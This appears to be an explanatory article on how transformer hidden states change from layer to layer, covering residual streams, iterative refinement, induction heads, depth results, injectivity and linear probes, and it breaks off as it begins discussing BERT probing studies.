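# How token representations change from layer to layer in transformer language models, and whether the change is progressive abstraction

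## How a token's vector passes through a transformer, and what abstraction means

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer represents each word or word piece in a text, called a token, as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It passes that vector through a stack of layers, each of which changes it, and then converts the result into a probability for every token that could come next. According to a common account, each layer re-expresses the text in more abstract terms than the layer before, starting with the identity of words and ending with their meaning. Researchers have examined this account by training small classifiers on the vectors, by decoding the vectors into words, and by removing or swapping layers. Their answers depend on the model, the part of the stack, and what they mean by "abstract".

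### From text to a prediction

Before a language model processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model has a table with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector called the token's embedding, and the model begins by looking up the embedding of each token in the text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives the example of "thanks for all the", whose four tokens are numbered 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model copies the rows with those numbers from the table. The embedding of "bank" is the same whether the text is about rivers or loans. It also doesn't encode the word's position in the text, so some models add a second vector for the position, and others account for the distance between tokens during attention.

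A layer has two parts. The first is attention, the only part that moves information between positions. For each token the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and turns the scores into weights:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

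weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₘ exp(score(i, m))

Here dₖ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and m runs over the positions that i can attend to. The weights are positive and sum to 1. Attention multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results, and another matrix maps the sum back to the dimension of the token's vector. Each layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, and the original 2017 transformer had eight per layer.

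Models that generate text from left to right compute the vector at each position using only that position and earlier ones. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken. If "tired" is replaced with "wide", "it" refers to the road. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a left-to-right model has not yet reached the deciding word when it processes "it", so the vector there may carry aspects of both nouns. Later words can't change that vector, so only the vectors at later positions can reflect which noun "it" refers to.

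The second part of the layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, adds a constant, and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero (ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)). The result scales a fixed vector belonging to that neuron, and the MLP's output is the sum of these scaled vectors plus a constant vector. ReLU's bend at zero makes it nonlinear, which makes stacking layers worthwhile. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) note in their review *Representation Learning* that a chain of purely linear steps amounts to a single linear step, and so cannot produce deeper or more abstract features.

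Before each part, the model normalizes a copy of the vector: it subtracts the mean of the numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. This keeps the numbers in a range in which training works well. If h is the vector that enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

where attention also draws on the normalized vectors at earlier positions. The first layer's h is the embedding, with any position vector added. Every later layer's h is the h_next of the layer below it. Researchers call the vector at one position after a given layer a hidden state.

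Both parts add their output to the vector, so after L layers the hidden state is the original input vector plus 2L updates, two from each layer. Jurafsky and Martin describe this running sum as a residual stream, which every component takes its input from and adds its output to. The vector has the same number of entries throughout, so designers can stack as many layers as they like. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, studied two recent open-weight models of fairly typical depth. Google's Gemma-4 12B has 48 layers and vectors of 3,840 numbers, and Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small has 42 layers and vectors of 4,096.

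After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, often the embedding table with its rows and columns exchanged. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function, the same exponentiate-and-divide step that produces the attention weights, turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the tables and matrices so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. This objective constrains the end of the stack but leaves open what the middle layers should represent. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the stream represents the current token in the early layers and usually the following token in the highest ones.

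### The example of "river bank"

A simplified example with four-number vectors, leaving out normalization, shows how one layer can build on another. The numbers represent, in order, the word "bank", water, a riverbank and landforms in general. The text is "river bank". The embedding of "river" is (0, 1, 0, 0). The embedding of "bank" is (1, 0, 0, 0), which doesn't indicate the kind of bank.

In the first layer, attention at "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.8 and "bank" itself a weight of 0.2 (scores of about 1.39 and 0 would give these weights). Suppose the value matrix passes on only the water number. Attention then adds 0.8 to the water number in the vector for "bank". The first layer's MLP has a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), where x₁ and x₂ are the first and second numbers in the vector. The neuron adds the result, ReLU(1 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.8, to the riverbank number, x₃. The second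 layer's attention adds nothing in this example. Its MLP has a neuron that computes ReLU(2x₃ − 1) = ReLU(1.6 − 1) = 0.6 and adds this to the landform number.

| Stage | word "bank" | water | riverbank | landform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, after attention | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, after the MLP | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Layer 2, after the MLP | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

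The second neuron reads x₃, which was zero in the embedding and is nonzero only because of the first layer. If the two neurons were in the opposite order, the landform neuron would read x₃ = 0 and compute ReLU(−1) = 0. In "savings bank" the water value is 0, so the first neuron computes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and the second also computes 0. The vector still contains the original word at its full value of 1.

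The last step turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. Suppose the only possible next words are "eroded", whose output vector is (0, 1, 1, 1), and "lent", whose output vector is (2, −1, 0, 0). Multiplying each output vector by the final hidden state, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives scores of 2.2 for "eroded" and 1.2 for "lent". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 73 and 27 percent. If the two layers had added nothing, the scores would have been 0 and 2, and "lent" would have had a probability of 88 percent.

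Real models use thousands of neurons per layer. Their vectors don't necessarily represent each concept with a single number, and each number's meaning may change from layer to layer.

### Where the idea of layered abstraction came from

The idea that depth brings abstraction is older than the transformer, and its best-known illustrations come from images. In *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009), Yoshua Bengio called a concept more abstract when its connection to sensory input is more remote and runs through other concepts. His example was the category "man". Photographs of men can have very different pixels, and a detector for the category would benefit from lower-level detectors for edges, shapes and parts of objects. Bengio was encouraged by the primate visual system, which also appears to process images in stages. In a later review, he and his colleagues argued that deep networks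 are also efficient because they can reuse one low-level feature in many higher-level ones, and the number of ways to do so can grow exponentially with depth. They claimed only that depth can lead to more abstract features, not that it must.

In a review article on deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) described an image network in which the first layer detects edges, the second detects small arrangements of edges, the third assembles these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect the objects. The network learns these features from data, and engineers do not design them.

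Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had already published pictures that fit this description. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of a random selection of feature maps, they found the nine strongest responses across a separate set of photographs and traced each one back to the pixels that caused it. Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses. These descriptions are Zeiler and Fergus's own interpretations of the pictures, and not every map fits the pattern. One map in layer 5 responded to the grass behind objects that had little in common.

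Text models need separate evidence, partly because their inputs are different. The examples in Bengio's *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) were images, video and audio, whose raw data are pixels or sound waves, far removed from meaning. In the 2009 work, he suggested that linguistic concepts might help researchers guess what the higher levels of an image network should represent. A language model starts with words or pieces of words. It can still abstract further, from a word to its sense or from a sentence to a fact, but there is no obvious equivalent of an image network's steps from edges to objects.

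Transformers also differ from convolutional networks in architecture. Convolutional networks usually include pooling, which summarizes neighbouring responses in a single number, and Bengio and colleagues describe this as building in abstraction by design. A transformer keeps a full-length vector for every token at every layer. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, each layer receives only the output of the layer beneath, so layer 5 must compute whatever it detects from layer 4's output. In a transformer, the residual stream can carry information past intermediate layers, so a neuron in the fortieth layer can respond directly to the original word if the layers in between have left it intact.

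The two kinds of network also have different targets. An image classifier has to give every photograph of a dog the same label, so training rewards it for discarding the differences between the photographs. A language model has to predict the exact next token, so "shore" is wrong if the next word was "bank". Even if its middle layers represented a meaning that both words share, its last layers would have to choose between the words. Harwath and colleagues nevertheless call a hierarchy of abstraction ordered by layer depth a recurring theme in research on images, speech and text. For text, they cite studies of BERT, a transformer from 2018.

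### Four testable meanings of abstraction

To test whether hidden states become more abstract, researchers need a measurable definition of abstraction. There are several, and a representation can meet one without meeting another. Abstraction can mean that a representation stays the same when the surface form changes, that a simple classifier can read a property from it, that what the classifier learns carries over to new cases, or that the model computes the representation from earlier, simpler ones.

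Invariance to surface form is the meaning of "abstraction" closest to everyday use. Two inputs that express the same thing differently should produce similar vectors, or at least vectors with the same value for some feature. Zeiler and Fergus tested a visual version of this by shifting, enlarging and rotating five photographs by varying amounts. Small changes had a large effect on the features in layer 1 and a much weaker effect on those in layer 7. The network's output was stable when the photographs were shifted or enlarged, but rotation changed it unless the object had rotational symmetry.

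Stability alone proves little, since a vector that never changed would also be stable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, therefore separate sensitivity from specificity. They discuss a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that other researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature is sensitive because it responds to images of the bridge and to descriptions of it in different languages. It is specific because it reaches its strongest values only when the bridge is present. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would be sensitive to the Golden Gate Bridge but not specific to it.

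A test of invariance also has to specify which change should make no difference. Harwath and colleagues played recorded speech to Gemma-4 12B and varied the text and image that accompanied it. Through the first 12 of the 48 layers, this hardly affected the vectors for the speech, whose similarity to a neutral reference stayed well above 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. After that, the similarity fell gradually. In Inkling-Small, it stayed very high until the last layer, apart from a small dip. They presume that Gemma incorporates the text and image once the speech representation is abstract enough, but the measurement shows only that invariance to context declined with depth. In the "river bank" example, too, the embedding is the vector least affected by context, and the model can represent a riverbank only by losing that invariance.

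How easily a property can be read from a hidden state is a separate question. To test this, researchers look for weights w and a constant b such that w · h + b is positive for hidden states with the property and negative for the rest. Such a classifier is called a probe. Zeiler and Fergus trained linear classifiers on successive layers of their network to recognize objects from Caltech-101, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose from 44.8 percent at layer 1 to 86.2 percent at layer 5 and was 85.5 percent at layer 7. On the larger Caltech-256, it kept rising after layer 5, from 65.6 percent there to 71.7 percent at layer 7. All the information the later layers have about a particular photograph is already in its pixels, so the gain comes from rearranging that information.

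Bengio and colleagues explain why a representation can be easy to read without being invariant. Invariant features discard information, whereas a representation that disentangles the factors behind the data keeps them all and lets each vary separately. The final vector for "river bank" is of this kind. If a model represented "riverside" as (0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6), a classifier that used only the fourth number, the value for landform, would treat the two alike. The full vectors would still differ, because only the one for "river bank" encodes the word "bank".

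A reading generalizes if it holds beyond the cases that the experimenter used to find it. Zeiler and Fergus kept the first seven layers of their network fixed and retrained only the final classifier on Caltech-101, with 30 images per class. This gave 86.5 percent accuracy, against 46.5 percent for a network that they trained from scratch on the same images. The features carried over less well to PASCAL 2012, whose images are full scenes that often contain several objects. There the network averaged 79.0 percent and the best competing method 82.2. In the small example, a probe can separate its training examples perfectly and still fail to generalize. A classifier trained only on "river bank" and "savings bank" can separate them by checking whether the water number exceeds 0.4. It then labels the boat in "river boat" a landform, because attention has added 0.8 of water there too.

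Bengio's definition requires a representation to be computed from earlier features, and a classifier cannot establish that it was. After the first attention step in the "river bank" example, the vector is (1, 0.8, 0, 0), and the rule x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 already separates "river bank" from "savings bank", where the sum is 1, and from "river boat", where it is 0.8. A classifier would therefore detect "river bank" before any neuron had computed it. Similarly, Zeiler and Fergus's pictures show what activates a dog-face map in layer 4, but not which of the textures in layer 3 it depends on.

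Even a complete record of the hidden states may not show whether a model computes landform from riverbank. Replacing the second-layer neuron ReLU(2x₃ − 1) with ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3) changes none of the numbers in the table. The new neuron also gives 0.6 for "river bank", and it agrees with the old one for every possible amount of "bank" and water. But it computes landform directly from those two amounts, without using the riverbank number. An experimenter can tell the two models apart by setting the riverbank number to zero between the layers, which lowers landform to 0 in the original model but leaves it at 0.6 in the altered one.

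## What the architecture permits: a new space at each layer or one shared space

Descriptions of deep learning often present a network's layers as a sequence of vector spaces, each more abstract than the one before. This is literally true of a plain feed-forward network, in which each layer computes

h_next = f(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix, b is a vector and f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. W can have any number of rows, so one layer may output 500 numbers and the next 200. The third number after one layer has no fixed relation to the third number after the next. Each layer also replaces its input, whereas a transformer layer adds to it, which changes what "a new space at each layer" can mean.

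### One running sum

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. For any two layers, such as the 2nd and the 30th, multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix gives what the paper calls virtual weights, which describe how strongly the later layer responds directly to the earlier one.

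The two architectures differ in which changes of coordinates leave a network's behaviour the same. In a plain network, an engineer can reorder the neurons of a single layer and adjust the matrices on either side without changing the rest of the network. In a transformer, leaving normalization aside, the engineer can rotate the residual stream, but has to rotate every matrix that connects to it in the same way. Rotating the output of only one layer would misalign it with the vector it is added to, so all the layers share one set of coordinates.

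Layers don't all have to use the same part of the shared space. An attention head typically works with 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream in a large model has thousands of dimensions, so two heads can add their results in directions that don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the token embeddings and output vectors mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for intermediate results. Many neurons still have to share those dimensions. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have added to the stream as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components free up space by reading information from the stream and adding its negative. For example, some MLP neurons have input and output weights that point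 in nearly opposite directions.

A running sum doesn't guarantee that a direction means the same thing at layer 5 and at layer 30, because a layer can move a feature by cancelling it in one direction and adding it in another. In the "river bank" example, a layer could subtract 1 from the number for the word "bank" and add 1 to a fifth, unused number. A layer can in principle do this to the whole vector at once. If R is a rotation matrix and the layer's update is F(h) = Rh − h, then h + F(h) = Rh, and every feature has a new direction.

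*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared the covariance matrices of the hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Each matrix records the directions in which the states vary and by how much. Two extreme dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those removed, the matrices became smoothly less similar as the number of layers between them increased. In several models, the last layer changed the covariance sharply.

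For each layer, the same researchers trained a linear map with an offset, called a tuned lens, to predict the model's final output from that layer's hidden state. A map trained on one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss tended to be larger where the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (the rank correlation between loss and similarity was −0.78). Neighbouring layers of Pythia represent much of their content in the same way, and distant layers do so less. The phrase "successive spaces" misdescribes the transformer's arithmetic, but it partly fits the directions that the model uses at different depths.

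### Refining a prediction step by step

A shared space suggests that layers gradually improve an estimate instead of building new concepts. This view of depth comes from research on residual networks, image networks that add each block's output to its input. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2016) contrasts it with the "representation view", in which every layer computes a new level of representation.

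They based their case partly on experiments by Andreas Veit and colleagues with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Removing any layer from a plain 15-layer network raised its error to about 90 percent, the level of random guessing, but removing a layer from a residual network reduced its performance only slightly. If each layer of the residual network had built an entirely new representation, removing one should have left the next with input it couldn't use.

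Greff and colleagues proposed that a group of blocks works on the same features, with the first block giving a rough estimate and the others improving it. Their condition is that the error, a feature's value after a block minus the value it is converging towards, averages zero over the inputs. They tested this on 5,000 photographs with a 50-layer residual network whose blocks form four groups. The error averaged close to zero in the first three groups, and its spread shrank from block to block. The fourth group underestimated the final values.

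However, a block that added a completely new feature would also meet the zero-average condition if the feature's positive and negative values balanced out. Greff and colleagues say that the evidence conflicts only with the assumption that each layer forms its own level of representation. Several layers could share a level, with a jump in abstraction between one group and the next. For residual networks, Greff and colleagues place these jumps where the dimensions of the representation change. A transformer's vector has the same length throughout, so its architecture marks no such boundaries.

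Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the refinement account a mathematical form. Let ℒ(h) be the loss, or prediction error, that results from applying the network's final classifier directly to a hidden state h. Let h_j be the state that enters block j and F_j the block's update, so that the next state is h_j + F_j. The Taylor expansion of the loss around h_j is

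ℒ(h_j + F_j) = ℒ(h_j) + F_j · ∇ℒ(h_j) + terms of order F_j²

The gradient ∇ℒ(h_j) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Applying the expansion to each block in turn, from block i to the end of the network, gives

ℒ(h_final) ≈ ℒ(h_i) + Σ_j F_j · ∇ℒ(h_j)

Training lowers the left-hand side. When the updates are small enough for the approximation to hold, training can do this by making the dot products negative, so that each update points at least partly against the gradient. Each block then resembles a step of gradient descent, applied to the hidden state instead of the weights.

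The "river bank" model behaves this way. Suppose the next word is "eroded" and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The loss is 2.13 when the output step is applied to the embedding, 0.51 when it is applied after the first layer, and 0.31 after the second. The dot products for the two layers are −2.11 and −0.24, while the actual changes in the loss are −1.61 and −0.20. The approximation is worse for the first layer, whose update is longer than the embedding.

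Yet the second layer of that model computes landform from riverbank, so the model also builds one concept on another. Steady refinement is compatible with layered abstraction, because refinement concerns how an update affects the prediction, while layered abstraction concerns the inputs from which a layer computes the update. The expansion also doesn't measure preparatory work. If a layer adds an intermediate result in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero, the dot product for that layer is zero, even if a later layer needs the result.

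Jastrzębski and colleagues concluded that the lower residual blocks in image networks tend to learn new representations and the higher blocks tend to refine them. In one network with ten blocks, the first few changed the representation greatly, and removing the first drastically reduced accuracy. Most of the later blocks made small changes, and removing one of them had little effect. The cosine between update and gradient was negative for all blocks, and in the deeper networks it was more strongly negative in the higher ones.

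Belrose and colleagues repeated the cosine measurement on a transformer, Pythia 6.9B. A cosine of −1 would mean that the update pointed in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At every one of the 32 layers, the cosine was negative at least 95 percent of the time. Its size never exceeded 0.05, but that is still far more than chance would produce. The vectors had 8,388,608 entries (4,096 numbers for each of 2,048 tokens), and only 5 percent of the cosines between random vectors with that many entries fell below −0.0006.

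The measurement is evidence of a consistent tendency towards refinement, but it describes only a small part of each update. With a cosine of −0.05, the component along the gradient accounts for 0.25 percent of the update's squared length. The other 99.75 percent is perpendicular to the gradient and has no first-order effect on the loss. The measurement doesn't show how much layered computation, if any, takes place in that perpendicular part.

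The tendency also appears in two recurrent language models, Mamba and RWKV. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, trained tuned lenses on both and found that their intermediate predictions improved steadily with depth. They argue that the refinement account depends on residual blocks that normalize their input and does not require attention. The original 2017 transformer instead normalized the sum after each addition, and Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the account applies to that design.

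### What a second layer makes possible

Small models show most clearly how one layer can depend on another. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with attention but no MLPs. With no layers, the model can predict the next token only from the current one, as when "Obama" follows "Barack". With one layer, each head can also use an earlier token to adjust the prediction. The heads work independently, so the model amounts to a large table of associations between an earlier token, the current token and the next one.

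In a two-layer model, attention heads in the second layer can use information that heads in the first layer have moved between token positions. Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models use this mainly to build induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. For example, if the text is "Ada Lovelace wrote notes Ada" and each word is one token, an induction head raises the probability that the next token is "Lovelace".

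In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position before it. It copies that token's identity into a part of the stream that the current token's identity doesn't use. The vector for "Lovelace" now contains a mark meaning "preceded by Ada". In the second layer, the induction head at the last position forms its query from the current token, "Ada". The keys come from the marks, so only the key at "Lovelace" matches. If a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0, softmax produces the weights in the last column.

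| Position | Token | Mark from layer 1 | Attention from position 5 in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none | 0.007 |
| 2 | Lovelace | preceded by "Ada" | 0.974 |
| 3 | wrote | preceded by "Lovelace" | 0.007 |
| 4 | notes | preceded by "wrote" | 0.007 |
| 5 | Ada | preceded by "notes" | 0.007 |

The head's value matrix extracts the identity of the token at position 2, and the output step turns it into a higher score for "Lovelace". A head in the first layer could not find position 2 by the same method, because the key there would depend only on the token "Lovelace" and its position, not on the "Ada" before it.

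Elhage and colleagues tested this explanation on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right places, even though ordinary statistics about which words go together were of no use. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports an experiment that cut the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output in a trained two-layer model, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged. Accuracy on the task fell by 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98 percent. By the end of training, the first layer contributed almost entirely by providing input to the second, though earlier in training it had also contributed to the output directly.

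An induction head meets one of the stricter tests of abstraction in a modest way. It responds to the relation "the token after an earlier copy of this one", whatever the tokens are, and computes it from a simpler result in the layer below. But that simpler result is no closer to meaning than the embeddings are, so building on an earlier layer's result doesn't always produce a more abstract concept in the everyday sense.

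### Limits on a single layer

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that one layer can't solve this task efficiently. In the paper's version of the task, the correct output at each position is the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. For a one-layer transformer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision per number to solve the task on texts of n tokens, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to n. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only with the logarithm of n.

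The proof uses a game between two players. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob has a number from 1 to k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at that position in her list. Alice doesn't know which bit he will need, so a message that always works must be at least k bits long.

The players then combine their information into a text of 2k + 1 tokens. Alice's bits fill the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros in the other odd positions, except the last, which also holds a question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the text is "0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?". The token after the earlier question mark is 0, the bit Bob wants, so solving the induction task at the last position gives him his answer.

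In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the whole text. Each of Alice's tokens contributes an amount that depends only on that token and its position, so Alice can add up her share without knowing Bob's number. She sends him the result, which takes a number of bits proportional to hmp, and he adds his own share and completes the computation. So hmp cannot be much smaller than k, because Alice's message would then be too short for Bob to get the answer.

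The theorem holds no matter how complex the computation at each position is, because a single layer has no second exchange between positions after each token has received information about what came before it. The bound has limited force in practice, though. With vectors of 3,840 numbers, as in Gemma-4 12B, and 16 bits per number, a single head of this idealized kind already has an hmp of 61,440. The theorem shows that the efficient solution needs two steps, but it doesn't rule out a one-layer solution of that size for a text of a few thousand tokens.

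Two layers can be enough for a more elaborate pattern. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) gives a construction in which two layers match the last k tokens, for any k, instead of only the last one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) lists recognizing correctly nested brackets as another task that a small single layer can't perform on long inputs.

### What greater depth adds

Some tasks do need more layers as the number of steps grows. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of the induction task in which the model must repeat the lookup k times, each time starting from the previous result. They showed that a depth proportional to log k is enough for an efficient transformer and, assuming a standard conjecture about parallel computing, also necessary.

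The logarithm arises because each layer can double the number of lookups covered. Once every position has a pointer to the result of one lookup, a layer can follow two pointers in succession and store the result of two lookups. The next layer can combine two of those results to cover four lookups, and the next can cover eight. Transformers that Sanford and colleagues trained on the task needed about the depth the theory predicts and learned a similar procedure.

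In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) extended this kind of result to two broader problems, recognizing regular languages and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. Recognizing regular languages includes tracking a system with a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't solve either problem for inputs of unlimited length, but Merrill and Sabharwal proved that depth proportional to log n is enough for inputs of length n. For the cups, a transformer can combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then pairs into fours, so that ten rounds cover 1,024 swaps.

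Their constructions also show what input sizes models of ordinary size can handle. Thirty-two layers, as in OLMo 7B, are enough for regular languages on inputs of up to 107 tokens and for networks of up to 128 points. Eighty layers, as in Llama 3.1 70B, are enough for about 440,000 tokens and 2.1 billion points. The constructions guarantee these sizes, and better constructions might allow larger ones. The proofs use a simplified form of attention, but in experiments the depth that trained transformers needed for hard regular languages closely matched the theory.

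Making the model wider is a poor substitute for making it deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that at fixed depth, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about constant-depth transformers that receive extra blank tokens as working space. Once they have enough of this space, more width gives them more storage but doesn't make their computation fundamentally more powerful.

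These theorems explain why depth can matter without implying that deeper layers hold more abstract concepts. Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers repeat the same block of layers, with the same weights, about log n times. Each repetition performs the same operation on the results of the last, so later results cover longer stretches of the input. The construction also erases old intermediate values from the residual stream so that they don't interfere with the next repetition. All of these theorems show what some setting of the weights can do, but not what training on text produces.

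### What layers can do with information

There is also something that no amount of depth can do. Let Y be some property of a text, such as whether "bank" in it means a riverbank, and let H_ℓ be the hidden states at all positions after layer ℓ. With the model's weights fixed, H_ℓ completely determines H_ℓ₊₁. It follows that

I(Y; H_ℓ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; H_ℓ)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. This is a case of the data-processing inequality of information theory. A layer can keep information about the input, discard it, or rearrange it so that a simple classifier or a later layer can use it more easily. It can't add any.

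The inequality applies to all positions together, so a single vector can still gain information, as the vector for "bank" does when attention brings in "river". The inequality also allows layers to add knowledge stored in the model's weights. If a layer adds "is in France" to the vector for "Paris", it adds no information about the input beyond what the token already determined, but later layers can use the fact more easily than if they had to extract it from the embedding.

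Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, argue that transformers lose no information about the prompt. They proved that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. This may be surprising if the layers perform abstraction, because a representation that treats two paraphrases alike has to ignore their wording. The theorem assumes that the weights start from a continuous random distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient steps of limited size, and that the model's functions are real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness.

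The squared distance between the final hidden states of two different prompts is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of landing in such a set. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights for which the distance isn't zero. They then show that gradient steps keep the probability of landing in the set at zero. Weights set by hand can still make the distance zero, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

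Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two that coincided at any layer of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the hidden states at all positions of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state. On 100 20-token prompts, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per prompt.

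Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states are "not abstractions but the prompt in disguise". This matters for privacy because anyone who stores the hidden states may in effect be storing the text. But the conclusion goes too far as a claim about abstraction. The theorem also covers untrained models with random weights, so distinct hidden states don't show whether a model has learned abstract features. In the "river bank" example, the vector gains a number for landforms without losing the word "bank".

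The result also depends on treating the numbers as exact. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more 4,000-token prompts than that, so some of them must share a final vector. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, though, and real texts might never share one. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that the individual parts of a transformer are not invertible for arbitrary vectors. Models are invertible only when the input is restricted to sequences of actual tokens.

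The size of the remaining differences matters more for abstraction. Two paraphrases could produce vectors that differ enough for an algorithm with a copy of the model to tell them apart, but too little to affect any later layer. The wording would then be lost for practical purposes. The smallest distances that Nikolaou and colleagues report grow with depth, but they aren't adjusted for the overall length of hidden states, which also varies between layers. They therefore don't show that the wording becomes more prominent relative to everything else in the vector. Information loss in a transformer is thus a matter of degree, and a useful test has to measure which differences between texts are large and which ones later layers can use.

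The transformer architecture permits layered abstraction, and some tasks reward building on earlier results, but the architecture doesn't require it. If every layer took its input only from directions that hold the original embeddings, and ignored everything that other layers had added, the stack would compute only what one very wide layer could. Similarly, Elhage and colleagues point out that without composition, their two-layer models would simply have more heads of the kind found in one-layer models. In the model they examined closely, most heads took no substantial part in composition, with the induction heads as the exception.

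## Probes: what a simple classifier can read at each layer

Testing whether trained models compute in the layered way the architecture permits requires measurements at every layer. The most common tool is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from hidden states. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio established the layer-by-layer use of linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). According to *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025), Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate linearly in deeper layers. Zeiler and Fergus had seen the same trend in their image network.

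To train a probe, a researcher runs a model on labelled texts without changing the model's weights, and saves the hidden states from one layer. For a property with several values, such as part of speech, the probe has a matrix W with one row per value and a vector b:

p(label | h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts only W and b. The researcher measures accuracy on texts that the probe did not train on, then repeats the procedure with a new probe for the next layer. This gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

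A rising curve means that a linear classifier can extract the property more easily from later layers, but not that the property is abstract. In the two-layer models with induction heads, the first layer copies the previous token's identity into each position. A probe for the previous token would therefore do much better after that layer than before it, even though the token's identity is a surface property of the text.

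A drop in probe accuracy at later layers is also hard to interpret. Those layers may have erased the property or encoded it in a way that a linear classifier can't use, or the information may still be present at other positions in the text.

### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

The best-known probing result for transformers concerns BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. BERT's vector for a word can draw on the words on both sides, unlike the vectors in models that generate text from left to right. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers with the stages of older language software, which typically tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out who did what to whom.

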